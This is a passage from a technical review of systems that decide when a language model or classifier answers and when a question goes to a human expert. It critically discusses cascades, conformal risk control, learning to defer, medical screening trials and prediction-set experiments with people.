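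Fanconi and van der Schaar first compared their cascade, which passes some questions from a smaller model to a larger one, with a random mix of the two models. On easy school science questions, with the larger model as the verifier, the cascade gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of computing cost as the random mix. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the difference was within the standard error. They then ran the whole system on 1,000 questions from each test, using the answer key as the expert, and measured the total system risk. On MedMCQA, the cascade had a lower total than either model alone with the same expert behind it. On MedQA, they found no clear gain, which they attribute to poor confidence estimates.

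Another problem is that the workshop paper's training formula never rewards asking the expert. It replaces the first term of the system risk with one minus the expected share of questions that the models answer correctly. A question that goes to the expert therefore adds 1 to the risk, just as a wrong answer does, plus the 0.1 penalty for the expert's time. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the totals are weak evidence about when to involve a person.

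### Long reasoning as a sign of doubt

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the length of a model's working as a simpler signal. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to write more when a question is hard for them. The system therefore sends a question to the expert when the working exceeds a set length. To defer 10% of questions, the operator sets the limit at the length that the working exceeded on 10% of past questions.

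They tested three reasoning models on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3 235B got 14 of the questions (2.8%) wrong. When the system deferred the 7.5% with the longest working, Qwen3's error rate on the rest fell to about 1% or slightly less. The expert would have received about 37 questions, of which Qwen3 had answered roughly ten incorrectly and the rest, more than two-thirds, correctly. With so few errors, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

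DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% as the system deferred up to 20% of questions, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. For OpenAI's o3, deferring the questions with the longest working did not improve accuracy on the rest. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised how long o3 reasons, which would weaken the link between length and difficulty. An operator who uses length to decide what to defer should therefore test that link again whenever the model changes.

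Reasoning models are also slow. Qwen3 took 126 seconds per question on average, and DeepSeek R1 took 90. To save time, Zellinger and Thomson first sent each question to Llama 3.1 405B, which does not reason at length and took 12 seconds. Llama could answer the question, pass it to the reasoning model, or send it directly to the expert.

If Llama handled half the questions without the reasoning model, the average time with Qwen3 should fall to 12.4 + 0.5 × 125.9, or about 75 seconds, a saving of 40%. The actual saving was 28%, because Llama kept the easy questions, which Qwen3 would have answered quickly. This saving implies that Qwen3 took about 155 seconds on average for the questions it still received. Llama also sent some of the hardest questions directly to the expert, which removed some of the longest waits, but this effect was smaller. Zellinger and Thomson call the overall slowdown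 "latency drag".

Using Llama saved time but reduced accuracy, because Llama alone got 30.6% of the questions wrong. When Llama handled half the questions, the system had to send 15–20% of all questions to the expert before its error rate fell below that of the reasoning model alone. The time figures don't include any delay from those referrals, because Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers instantly and perfectly. With a real expert, putting a fast model in front could make the average wait longer.

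### A guarantee on the error rate

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), designed for labelling data, adds a statistical guarantee to a chain of two models and a person. It gives each question an uncertainty score and uses two thresholds to divide the questions into three groups. A fast model labels the questions with the lowest scores, a reasoning model labels those in the middle, and a person labels the rest.

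HyPAC chooses the thresholds using a calibration set in which people have labelled most of the questions. For each pair of thresholds, it estimates the error rate and adds a margin for sampling error. It then uses the cheapest pair for which this total is no higher than the permitted error rate. In the main experiments, the aim was to be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 5%.

The guarantee has two weak points. The standard margin relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples, and in some of the researchers' own tests the error exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee allows. They also offer margins that are valid for small samples, but these save less. The proof also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which may not be true even if it is more accurate overall.

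The best-known result is a 78.51% cut in labelling cost on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with having a person label every question. Zeng and colleagues counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest reply they allowed the models, and used the answer key as the human's answers. Counting a human label as a different number of tokens would change the percentage.

The figure also leaves out the human labels used for calibration. The researchers calibrated on 300 of the 500 questions, using human labels for about 270 of them, and measured the saving on the other 200. The total cost on those 200 equalled that of about 43 human labels. Adding the 270 gives 313, compared with 500 for labelling everything by hand, so the saving on this set would be about 37%. On a set of 10,000 questions, the calibration labels would barely reduce the saving.

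The reasoning model alone answered 96% of MATH-500 correctly, so its 4% error rate met the 5% limit. HyPAC's average error rate was also 4%. But 300 calibration questions are too few to establish that a model with a 4% error rate meets the limit, because the statistical margin is nearly two percentage points. Human labels therefore partly made up for the small calibration set, and also let the fast model handle more of the questions.

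Zeng and colleagues also ran the method without the reasoning model, which shows how much a stronger model in the middle helps. Savings in the table are relative to having a person label everything.

| Test | Fast model's accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Saving, fast model and person | Saving, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 92.7% | 97.6% | 62.1% | 86.5% |
| MATH-L5 (hardest MATH level) | 91.1% | 94.7% | 63.0% | 72.6% |
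| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 96.0% | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 79.1% | 89.0% | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 79.8% | 81.6% | 49.0% | 49.4% |

The reasoning model helped most on coding and mathematics. It added almost nothing on MMLU-Redux, where it was less than two percentage points more accurate than the fast model. The savings varied a lot between random splits of the data. When the fast model was paired with a person on MATH-500, the standard deviation was 12 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

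### Human judgement as the target

People can also set the standard without answering any questions at run time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that judges which of two chatbot replies or summaries people would prefer. It uses up to three models in order, starting with the cheapest. Each model gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the pair to the next. If the last model is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

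The models' own stated confidence was a poor guide to how often people would agree with them, and GPT-4's tended to be too high. Jung and colleagues instead show a model a few examples of one annotator's past choices and ask it to judge the new pair, then repeat this with examples from other annotators. The more these simulated annotators agree, the higher the confidence. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between its confidence and how often people agreed with it.

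The procedure sets the thresholds using a calibration set of 500 pairs that people had already judged. It starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step as long as a cautious estimate of the disagreement rate stays within the limit. With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, the verdicts given then agree with people at the target rate.

When GPT-4 judged every pair from real conversations with chatbots, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system gave a verdict on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. The two cheaper models supplied more than four-fifths of the verdicts. With a target of 80%, replacing GPT-4 with another cheap model still worked and cost about an eighth as much as using GPT-4 for everything. That version gave verdicts on 68% of pairs, compared with 78% with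 GPT-4 included.

This guarantee covers only the pairs on which the system gives a verdict, whereas Conformal Arbitrage averages the loss over all questions. Suppose α is 10%, the Primary defers 60% of questions, and every disagreement with the Guardian falls among the other 40%. A quarter of the released answers could then differ from the Guardian's choice without the average loss exceeding α. An operator who worries mainly about released answers should prefer the kind of guarantee that Jung and colleagues use.

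The human labels in these tests came from ordinary users and annotators rather than experts in a field. The system also gave no verdict on more than a third of the pairs at the 85% target. A company comparing chatbots can ignore those pairs, but a patient's question still needs an answer. People also agreed less on the pairs without a verdict. At the 90% target, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority's preference on those pairs, compared with 90% on the others.

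An expert who comes last will therefore receive unusually difficult questions, where the assumption that the expert makes no mistakes is least realistic. Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts by their error rate on the difficult questions rather than on all questions. They also think it more practical to find an expert who suits the model than to adapt a very large commercial model to the expert.

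## The case for a deferral rule fitted to the expert

An operator who chooses an expert with a good record on difficult questions, as Zellinger and Thomson recommend, can still defer the wrong questions, because a small score gap suggests that the Primary is unsure but not that the expert will do better.

Suppose a hospital's Primary defers 100 questions to a pharmacist, half about drug doses and half about rare metabolic disorders. Suppose also that the Primary's top option is right on 70 of the 100 and the pharmacist is right on 60.

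| Subject | Both right | Only the Primary right | Only the pharmacist right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (50) | 32 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Metabolic disorders (50) | 13 | 22 | 2 | 13 |
| All (100) | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

Deferring all 100 questions corrects 15 of the Primary's errors but replaces 25 right answers with wrong ones, so users get 10 fewer correct answers than they would from the Primary alone. Yet the guardrail loss on these questions is zero if every shortlist includes the pharmacist's choice.

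A rule that accounted for what the pharmacist knows would defer the dose questions and let the Primary answer the others, giving 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers. A perfect rule, which always picked whichever of the two was right, would give 85.

### What the guardrail loss leaves out

The guardrail loss measures departure from the Guardian, so it has no term for questions that the Primary gets right and the Guardian gets wrong. If the pharmacist's choice scores 1 and every other option scores 0, the loss is 1 on each question where the Primary releases an answer that differs from the pharmacist's. If the operator lowered λ until the Primary released all 100 answers, the loss would be 1 on at least 40 questions, even though ten more users would get a correct answer.

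The scoring that Overman and Bayati used on TruthfulQA ignores departures from a mistaken Guardian, which only partly solves the problem. Releasing all 100 answers would give a total loss of 15, from the questions that only the pharmacist gets right. The 25 that only the Primary gets right would still earn no credit. Under either scoring, a stricter risk budget leads to more deferral, which lowers accuracy in this example.

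One fix, subtracting a point whenever the Primary is right and the expert is wrong, would lose the guarantee of conformal risk control, because deferring such a question would raise the loss and the guarantee does not cover losses that can rise with λ. A simpler precaution is to count how many questions the Primary and the expert each got right among the calibration questions the rule would defer. This needs no extra expert time, but it does need known answers.

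### The limits of the optimality theorem

Overman and Bayati's optimality theorem compares their rule only with other thresholds on the score gap, so it does not address this objection. If the Primary's top score leads the next by 0.05 on both a dose question and a metabolic question, no threshold can defer one and release the other.

The theorem also ranks thresholds by a benefit separate from accuracy, such as money saved, and assumes that this benefit never grows as λ rises. With a nearly optimal threshold, the hospital would pay nearly the lowest possible amount to stay close to a pharmacist who is less accurate than the Primary on the deferred questions.

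Overman and Bayati compare their rule to Chow's rule for rejecting cases, which is optimal when every rejection incurs the same loss. That assumption is reasonable if the machine only hands the case back, but an expert who takes the case may get it wrong, and is more likely to on some subjects than others.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model on the results of the whole system, including the person behind it. They called this learning to defer. For each training case, s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model answers, and training minimises the sum over all cases of

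(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

The older approach, rejection learning, uses a fixed penalty instead of the expert's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who never makes mistakes. The model's confidence alone is then a sound basis for deferral.

This result also shows when the objection from the pharmacist example does not apply. If the hospital only wants answers that match the pharmacist's, the pharmacist is right by definition, so the expert's loss is always zero. The same is true of someone telling a robot which bowl they meant. The objection matters when something other than the expert's opinion, such as a biopsy, determines who was right.

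Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the kind that lacks pigment. A confidence rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, they argue that if a judge's decisions are unfair to some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

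Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every error counts equally:

defer if P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right on this case)

The expected error on a case is one minus the answerer's chance of being right, so giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right minimises the total expected error. If asking the expert carries a penalty c, measured on the same scale as errors, the model should defer only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c. With c at 0.10, a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer alone even if the expert's chance is 85%.

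Nobody observes these probabilities directly, so the system has to learn them from past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more option for the classifier to choose. Their training loss for each case is

−log p(right answer) − E × log p(defer)

where E is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, training rewards only the right answer. When the expert was right, it rewards both the right answer and "defer".

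With enough data and a flexible enough model, this produces the rule above. If the expert's chance of being right is e, the ideal output for "defer" is e/(1 + e), and the ideal output for each answer is that answer's chance of being right divided by (1 + e). Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.70 chance of being right. If the expert's chance is 0.60, the outputs are about 0.44 for that answer and 0.38 for "defer", so the model answers. If the expert's chance is 0.90, they are about 0.37 and 0.47, so the model defers to the expert.

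Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also make the classifier more useful. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither well. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller.

An operator who rents a language model cannot retrain it in this way. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also study a two-stage version that leaves the model unchanged. It treats the finished model as one of the available experts, and the operator trains only a small router to choose among them. Training the router still requires examples of the human expert's work.

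Learning to defer minimises the expected loss but does not keep it under a chosen limit. An operator could combine it with a risk budget by using separate data to list the subjects that the Primary always answers, then calibrating λ for the rest. The guardrail loss on the listed subjects would not change with λ, so the average loss still could not rise as λ grew. The guarantee would hold as long as some threshold met the budget. In the pharmacist example, with the TruthfulQA scoring, listing metabolic disorders would add 2 to the total guardrail loss and yield 20 more correct answers.

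### A fitted rule in medical screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) is the best-known test of deferral against real clinicians' decisions. For each new case, its system, CoDoC, takes as input only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic AI. It uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the ranges where they did better. Because cancers are rare, few past cases fall at any given score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. A deferral rule can thus take some account of the expert even if it uses only the model's score.

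The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the usual British procedure, two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. CoDoC cleared or flagged some women based on the AI's output and left the rest to the usual procedure. The table compares the original readings with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC.

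| Who decided | Women with cancer correctly flagged | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to produce fewer false alarms, CoDoC did at least as well as the two readers on both measures and left clinicians with about a third of their usual work. The readings came from old records, so the test could not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases the AI passed on.

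CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial systems that detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of them, without missing more cases. With the other two, they showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

The mammography version also needed a lot of data. The researchers fitted it to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose its settings. Routine screening had already produced the readings and biopsy results, so nobody had to label cases for the study. A law firm or an engineering consultancy is unlikely to have an archive like that.

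Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a more recent Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which a simpler rule performed well. An AI cleared the mammograms it classed as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto reports that the rise in recalls was within the trial's permitted margin, but according to the abstract on cancer.fr it was not. The rule relied on the AI's risk category and apparently was not fitted to the radiologists' strengths. Since the radiologists also had the AI's help, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from deferral.

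### The price of fitting a rule

A few hundred expert labels are enough to set a single threshold, but a fitted rule usually needs far more. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), the standard methods used 8,000 labels from each expert for a skin-lesion task and 50,000 for a task on everyday photographs. When someone joins or leaves the team, the operator typically has to retrain the rule and may need new labels to do it.

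Even a crude comparison takes a fair number of labeled questions. In the pharmacist example, exactly one of the two is right on 40% of the questions. By a standard calculation, detecting the ten-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 300 labeled questions. Covering ten subjects with differences of that size would take about 3,000 for each expert, though the operator can pick suitable questions from ordinary logs.

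Bary and colleagues propose a way to choose among several experts without training a rule. For each case, conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels. If the set holds one label, the model's answer stands. Otherwise, the system picks the expert who has been right most often in past cases involving only those labels. If the model cannot tell a mole from a melanoma, for example, the case goes to the expert with the best record of distinguishing those two, even if that expert is mediocre on other lesions.

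This took 840 labels per expert for skin lesions. With one of the three image models tested, the model alone was right on 81.2% of cases and the best expert on 80.6%. Together, the model and the nine experts reached 89.6%, with 39% of cases deferred. The best trained rule reached 89.2% and deferred only 15% of cases. On the photographs, the new method used 1,500 labels per expert, and the strongest trained rule needed between about 11,400 and 17,700 before it was reliably better.

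Adding an expert requires only a small set of labels and no retraining. But the skin experts were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% (chance among seven labels) to 80%. The method also chooses which expert to ask without checking whether that expert is likely to beat the model. With only one expert, it would become a confidence rule with a cut-off that the operator had tuned for accuracy.

Another way to save labels is to ask fewer experts about each training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) picks one expert at random for each case. It then requests that expert's answer with a probability that depends on how much the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The method weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being requested, so an answer from an expert picked with probability 1/4 and then asked with probability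 1/2 counts eight times. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual expert queries. It assumes that the operator already knows the right answer to every training case.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice of expert to include what extra information the expert sees. The system chooses both together and counts the cost of each. A junior pharmacist with the patient's kidney results may be a better choice than a senior one without them. The method can learn from records where some of the extra information is missing, but it needs every expert's unaided answer on every training case, so it saves more on information than on expert time.

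Pooling labels from a whole team costs even less. Madras and colleagues suggest that a rule trained on many people's decisions could carry over to new people, because human errors follow common patterns. Such a rule would still work when staff change, but it would ignore what each individual does unusually well. None of these methods handles an expert whose judgement changes over time, which is also a problem for a calibrated threshold.

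### Are the model's hard questions hard for people too?

Whether fitting is worth the effort depends mostly on how accurate experts are on the questions a model would defer. Their overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this. If the Primary defers 20% of questions, an expert who is right on 90% of all questions might be right on 97.5% of those the Primary answers alone and only 60% of those it defers. Zellinger and Thomson call this possible effect "accuracy drag", though they did not measure it.

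A comparison on 200 hospital cases gives a rough idea of its size. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports that medical experts outperformed ConfiDx, a system that here used a version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted for diagnosis. One group of experts made 162 correct diagnoses, or 81%. The paper's counts also show how often the model agreed with them:

| | Model agreed | Model disagreed |
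|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 148 | 14 |
| Expert wrong | 10 | 28 |

If the model was no more accurate than these experts, it was wrong on at least 38 cases, and the experts were right on only 14 of the cases it got wrong. The experts were therefore at most 37% accurate on those cases, less than half their overall rate. The true figure may be higher, because the model seems to have had the experts' diagnoses as a reference, which could have made it agree with them more often.

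Deferral can still help when the expert's accuracy on these cases is low. If the model gets a question wrong, an expert who is right a third of the time is an improvement. Deferral does harm when the model is unsure but right and the expert is wrong. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate the model and the expert each are on questions where the model is unsure, and the counts do not separate those questions from the rest.

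Other medical studies found that people and AI fail on different cases, a pattern that a fitted rule can exploit. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. A rule that combined the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

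Breast screening shows a similar difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman has been cleared. Many of the cancers that the readers missed were evidently not hard for the AI to detect.

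A sensible rule might then give some uncertain cases to the AI instead of the person. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several arrangements, including one in which the AI decided the uncertain cases and one that combined its decision with the radiologist's. The combined version had an area under the curve, a measure of how well readings separate cancers from healthy cases, of 88.4%, compared with 83.0% for unaided radiologists.

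These screening systems are specialised image classifiers. For language models, much of the evidence comes from exams. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models now match or exceed trained physicians on kidney-medicine board exams, but that the studies showing this rely on multiple-choice questions. This matters less for a scheme that also chooses among fixed options, but exam questions still leave out much of what a doctor would learn from the patient.

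Experts with access to a model can still do worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without one had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If the physicians had been the fallback for that model, deferring to them could have made the answers worse.

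Later results are mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a model's ordinary advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). In the study of 200 hospital cases, the model's help did not substantially improve the experts' diagnoses either, but they became better at recognising when the evidence was uncertain.

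Comparisons outside medicine seem scarcer. The photographs that Bary and colleagues used came with labels from 2,571 people, who were right 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 91–93% for the three image models. But recognising a cat or a lorry takes no expertise, so we can infer little from this about lawyers or engineers. In mathematics, Zellinger and Thomson guessed in 2025 that able mathematicians would beat models on problems that need ingenuity, but get bored with routine ones and do worse than the models. They would therefore test candidates for the expert's job only on the first kind. Models have become much stronger at mathematics since then, so an operator should check where the model fails before setting such a test.

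### When experts disagree

Many people may serve as the Guardian in a deferral scheme, and they will not always agree. In the British mammography records, two readers with arbitration found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the first reader alone. If a hospital calibrated its system on double readings but sent deferred cases to one radiologist, its Guardian would be weaker than the one it had measured.

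Disagreement among experts also increases deferral. Suppose 60% of a hospital's pharmacists would choose option B on some question and 40% would choose option C. A Primary that answers B will differ from a randomly chosen pharmacist 40% of the time, and no other answer would do better. If the calibration set contains many questions like this, the threshold may rise until the Primary defers them. The user's answer then depends on which pharmacist is on duty, and two pharmacists picked at random would agree only 52% of the time.

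Using the majority view of three pharmacists as the calibration label helps only a little. The majority would choose B about 65% of the time, so the Primary would still differ from it on 35% of such questions. Labelling would also take three times as long. The operator would then need three pharmacists for every deferred question, because the calibration assumes that users get the majority view.

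Bringing in extra people only when there is a disagreement takes less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which people first read every mammogram by the usual two-reader procedure, without seeing the AI's result. If their final decision was not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas marked. The AI's result could therefore trigger another review even when the first readers were confident, which a rule based on the AI's own uncertainty would not do. But people still had to read every case first, and deferral is meant to save that work.

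## Whether a shortlist helps the expert

The operator has to decide which options to show the Guardian. By default, Conformal Arbitrage shows only the shortlist, so a pharmacist who receives a deferred question never sees the options that the Primary scored too low.

A shortlist saves the Guardian reading when there are many options. Overman and Bayati note that many applications have far more than four, and that sending them all to the Guardian would eliminate most of the savings. A shortlist also limits the Guardian's caution. A safety reviewer with a free choice might always pick "decline to answer". If the Primary scores that option far below a useful reply, the shortlist leaves it out, and calibration limits the average loss of safety. This limit on caution helps little when the expert already weighs usefulness against risk.

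The drawback of a shortlist is that it may omit the right option, and then the expert cannot choose it. The list may also steer the expert, who can infer from it what the Primary would answer.

### The full list on TruthfulQA

Overman and Bayati repeated their TruthfulQA test but let the Guardian choose from all four options. They kept the same thresholds, so the Guardian received the same questions. With α at 0.10, accuracy rose from 0.766 to 0.785, compared with 0.833 for the Guardian alone. Released answers account for 4.8 of the 6.7 points between the default scheme and the Guardian alone, and shortlists account for the other 1.9. The table gives the same breakdown for other budgets. Its last column, calculated from the average shortlist length across all questions, excludes shortlists with only one option.

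| α | Accuracy with shortlist | Accuracy with full list | Points lost to released answers | Points lost to shortlists | Options on a deferred shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.687 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.766 | 0.785 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Most of the loss comes from released answers, which the Guardian never sees under either arrangement. But the effect on the questions that reach the Guardian is larger than the shortlist column shows. At α = 0.25, shortlists lowered overall accuracy by 6.6 points, but the Guardian received only 27.7% of the questions, so accuracy on those questions fell by about 24 points. At α = 0.10, it fell by about 3 points.

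These results also help explain why random routing beat the default scheme at α = 0.25. With the full list, the scheme was 4.6 points more accurate than random routing at equal cost. At tight budgets, the shortlist does little harm but saves little reading, since at α = 0.05 it removed only about one option for every seven questions.

Overman and Bayati report that sending the full list costs 7–10% more on average than sending a shortlist, although their tables show 9.6% at α = 0.25 and only 3.4% at α = 0.10. The difference is small because the Guardian reads the instructions and the question either way, and its reply is the same length. To estimate the cost of a shorter prompt, the researchers assumed that half the prompt was fixed and scaled the other half by the share of options sent, so the exact figures depend on that assumption.

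How much time a shortlist saves a person depends on how long the options are. Suppose a pharmacist spends four minutes on a patient's record and five seconds on each of four drug names. Removing one name cuts the total time by about 2%. If the options are draft letters that take a minute each, removing one cuts it by an eighth. Nobody could read a full list of several hundred diagnoses, so the expert would need the shortlist and a way to search the rest.

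An operator who shows the expert the full list can also calibrate for it, which should send the expert fewer questions. A deferred question then has no guardrail loss, whatever is on the shortlist. A question counts as a miss only if the Primary answers it alone and the expert would have chosen something else. In the tap-water example, the Primary scored the options 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Suppose the expert would choose the lowest-scored option. By the usual count, the question is a miss until the threshold reaches 0.30 and that option joins the shortlist. With the full list, it is a miss only until the threshold reaches 0.05 and the question goes to the expert.

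This loss still never rises with λ, so the guarantee holds, and the threshold can only fall or stay the same. Overman and Bayati did not recalibrate, but interpolating their results suggests that the full list would match the default scheme's accuracy of 0.766 with roughly 55% of questions deferred, instead of 62%.

### Choosing the same option from a shorter list

The default arrangement also depends on the unstated assumption that shortening the list doesn't change the expert's choice, as long as that choice is still on it. The limit on how many users get a different answer holds only if this is true, because the expert chooses from all the options during calibration but from a shortlist once the service is running. Showing the expert the full list removes the need for this assumption.

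A model can satisfy the consistency condition automatically. Overman and Bayati appear to have had the Guardian score all four options once and then taken the shortlisted option with the highest score. Removing an option cannot change which of the others has the highest score, so their experiments could not have revealed any inconsistency.

The options on a shortlist can change how an expert scores each one. A doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism" on a list may go back to check the patient's heart rate, then settle on a different diagnosis. Without that option on the list, the doctor might not check. Suppose the Primary defers 62% of questions, and on 5% of those the shorter list makes the expert switch to another option. About 3% of users could then get a different answer, on top of the share α that the guarantee allows.

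Some switches are improvements, so a service that cares about accuracy needs only a weaker assumption. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies people who must choose from a set of labels picked by a classifier. The paper defines harm as a case where someone would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system. It assumes that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one, as long as the right option stays on it. Harm then occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the right option is missing. Overman and Bayati later used the same loss and calibration rule for TruthfulQA.

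Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a version that experiments can test, in which people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. Some people may then switch from right to wrong if at least as many switch from wrong to right. This limits the extra harm, because only people who would have been wrong alone can switch from wrong to right. But the limit is loose, because if an expert working alone is wrong on 20% of questions and the right option is nearly always on the shortlist, it allows almost 20 percentage points of extra harm.

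Average accuracy is easier to protect. Even under the testable assumption, it can fall at most α below the expert's unaided accuracy, because the improvements at least cancel out the new mistakes. But the expert must still choose consistently if the service is meant to reproduce the expert's judgement.

Simulations can make much stronger assumptions. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates one expert who is right whenever the true label is in the set and another who guesses at random. Real experts presumably fall between the two.

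### Experiments with people

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed making experts choose from a shortlist of labels, but tested the idea only in simulation. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it with 2,751 people recruited online, who were not domain experts. They gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted images of everyday things such as chairs, dogs and trucks, with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

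In one version, people had to choose from the classifier's set. In the other, they could also select "Other" and pick any label. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at all the competitive settings. When they could leave the set, they gave a wrong answer when it contained the right label more often than they found the right label outside it. Except on easy images, people were also more accurate when a set containing the right label was smaller, which supports the testable assumption.

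These results favour a restricted list, but the participants were less accurate than the classifier, so it is unsurprising that they did better when they had to choose from its suggestions. A missing option would do more harm when the expert knows more than the Primary. Some of the benefit may also have come from sets with only one label, where people had no choice and the classifier was in effect answering alone.

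Straitouri and colleagues measured harm using these data and 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people in an earlier study. They found some harm at every threshold that removed any labels. The threshold that gave the highest average accuracy was too low to keep harm to at most 1% of images. An operator may therefore have to accept lower accuracy to overrule fewer people who would have been right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show that conformal prediction generally doesn't produce the sets that make people most accurate.

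A randomised trial let people choose labels that were not on the list they were shown. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, paid 450 members of the public to identify either an object shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing named in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people saw no suggestions, 50 always saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The two kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the right label.

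Conformal sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with no suggestions, and by 0.4 to 0.7 compared with the top three labels. People were clearly faster with them on the Wikipedia task but not on the others, perhaps because reading the list takes some effort.

These gains would probably be smaller in a deferral scheme, because they were largest when the set contained a single label, and Conformal Arbitrage never sends such questions to the expert. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same length, but the version with longer sets had fewer single-label sets. The model alone was right on 67.2% of these comments, so asking people made the answers less accurate even with the shorter sets.

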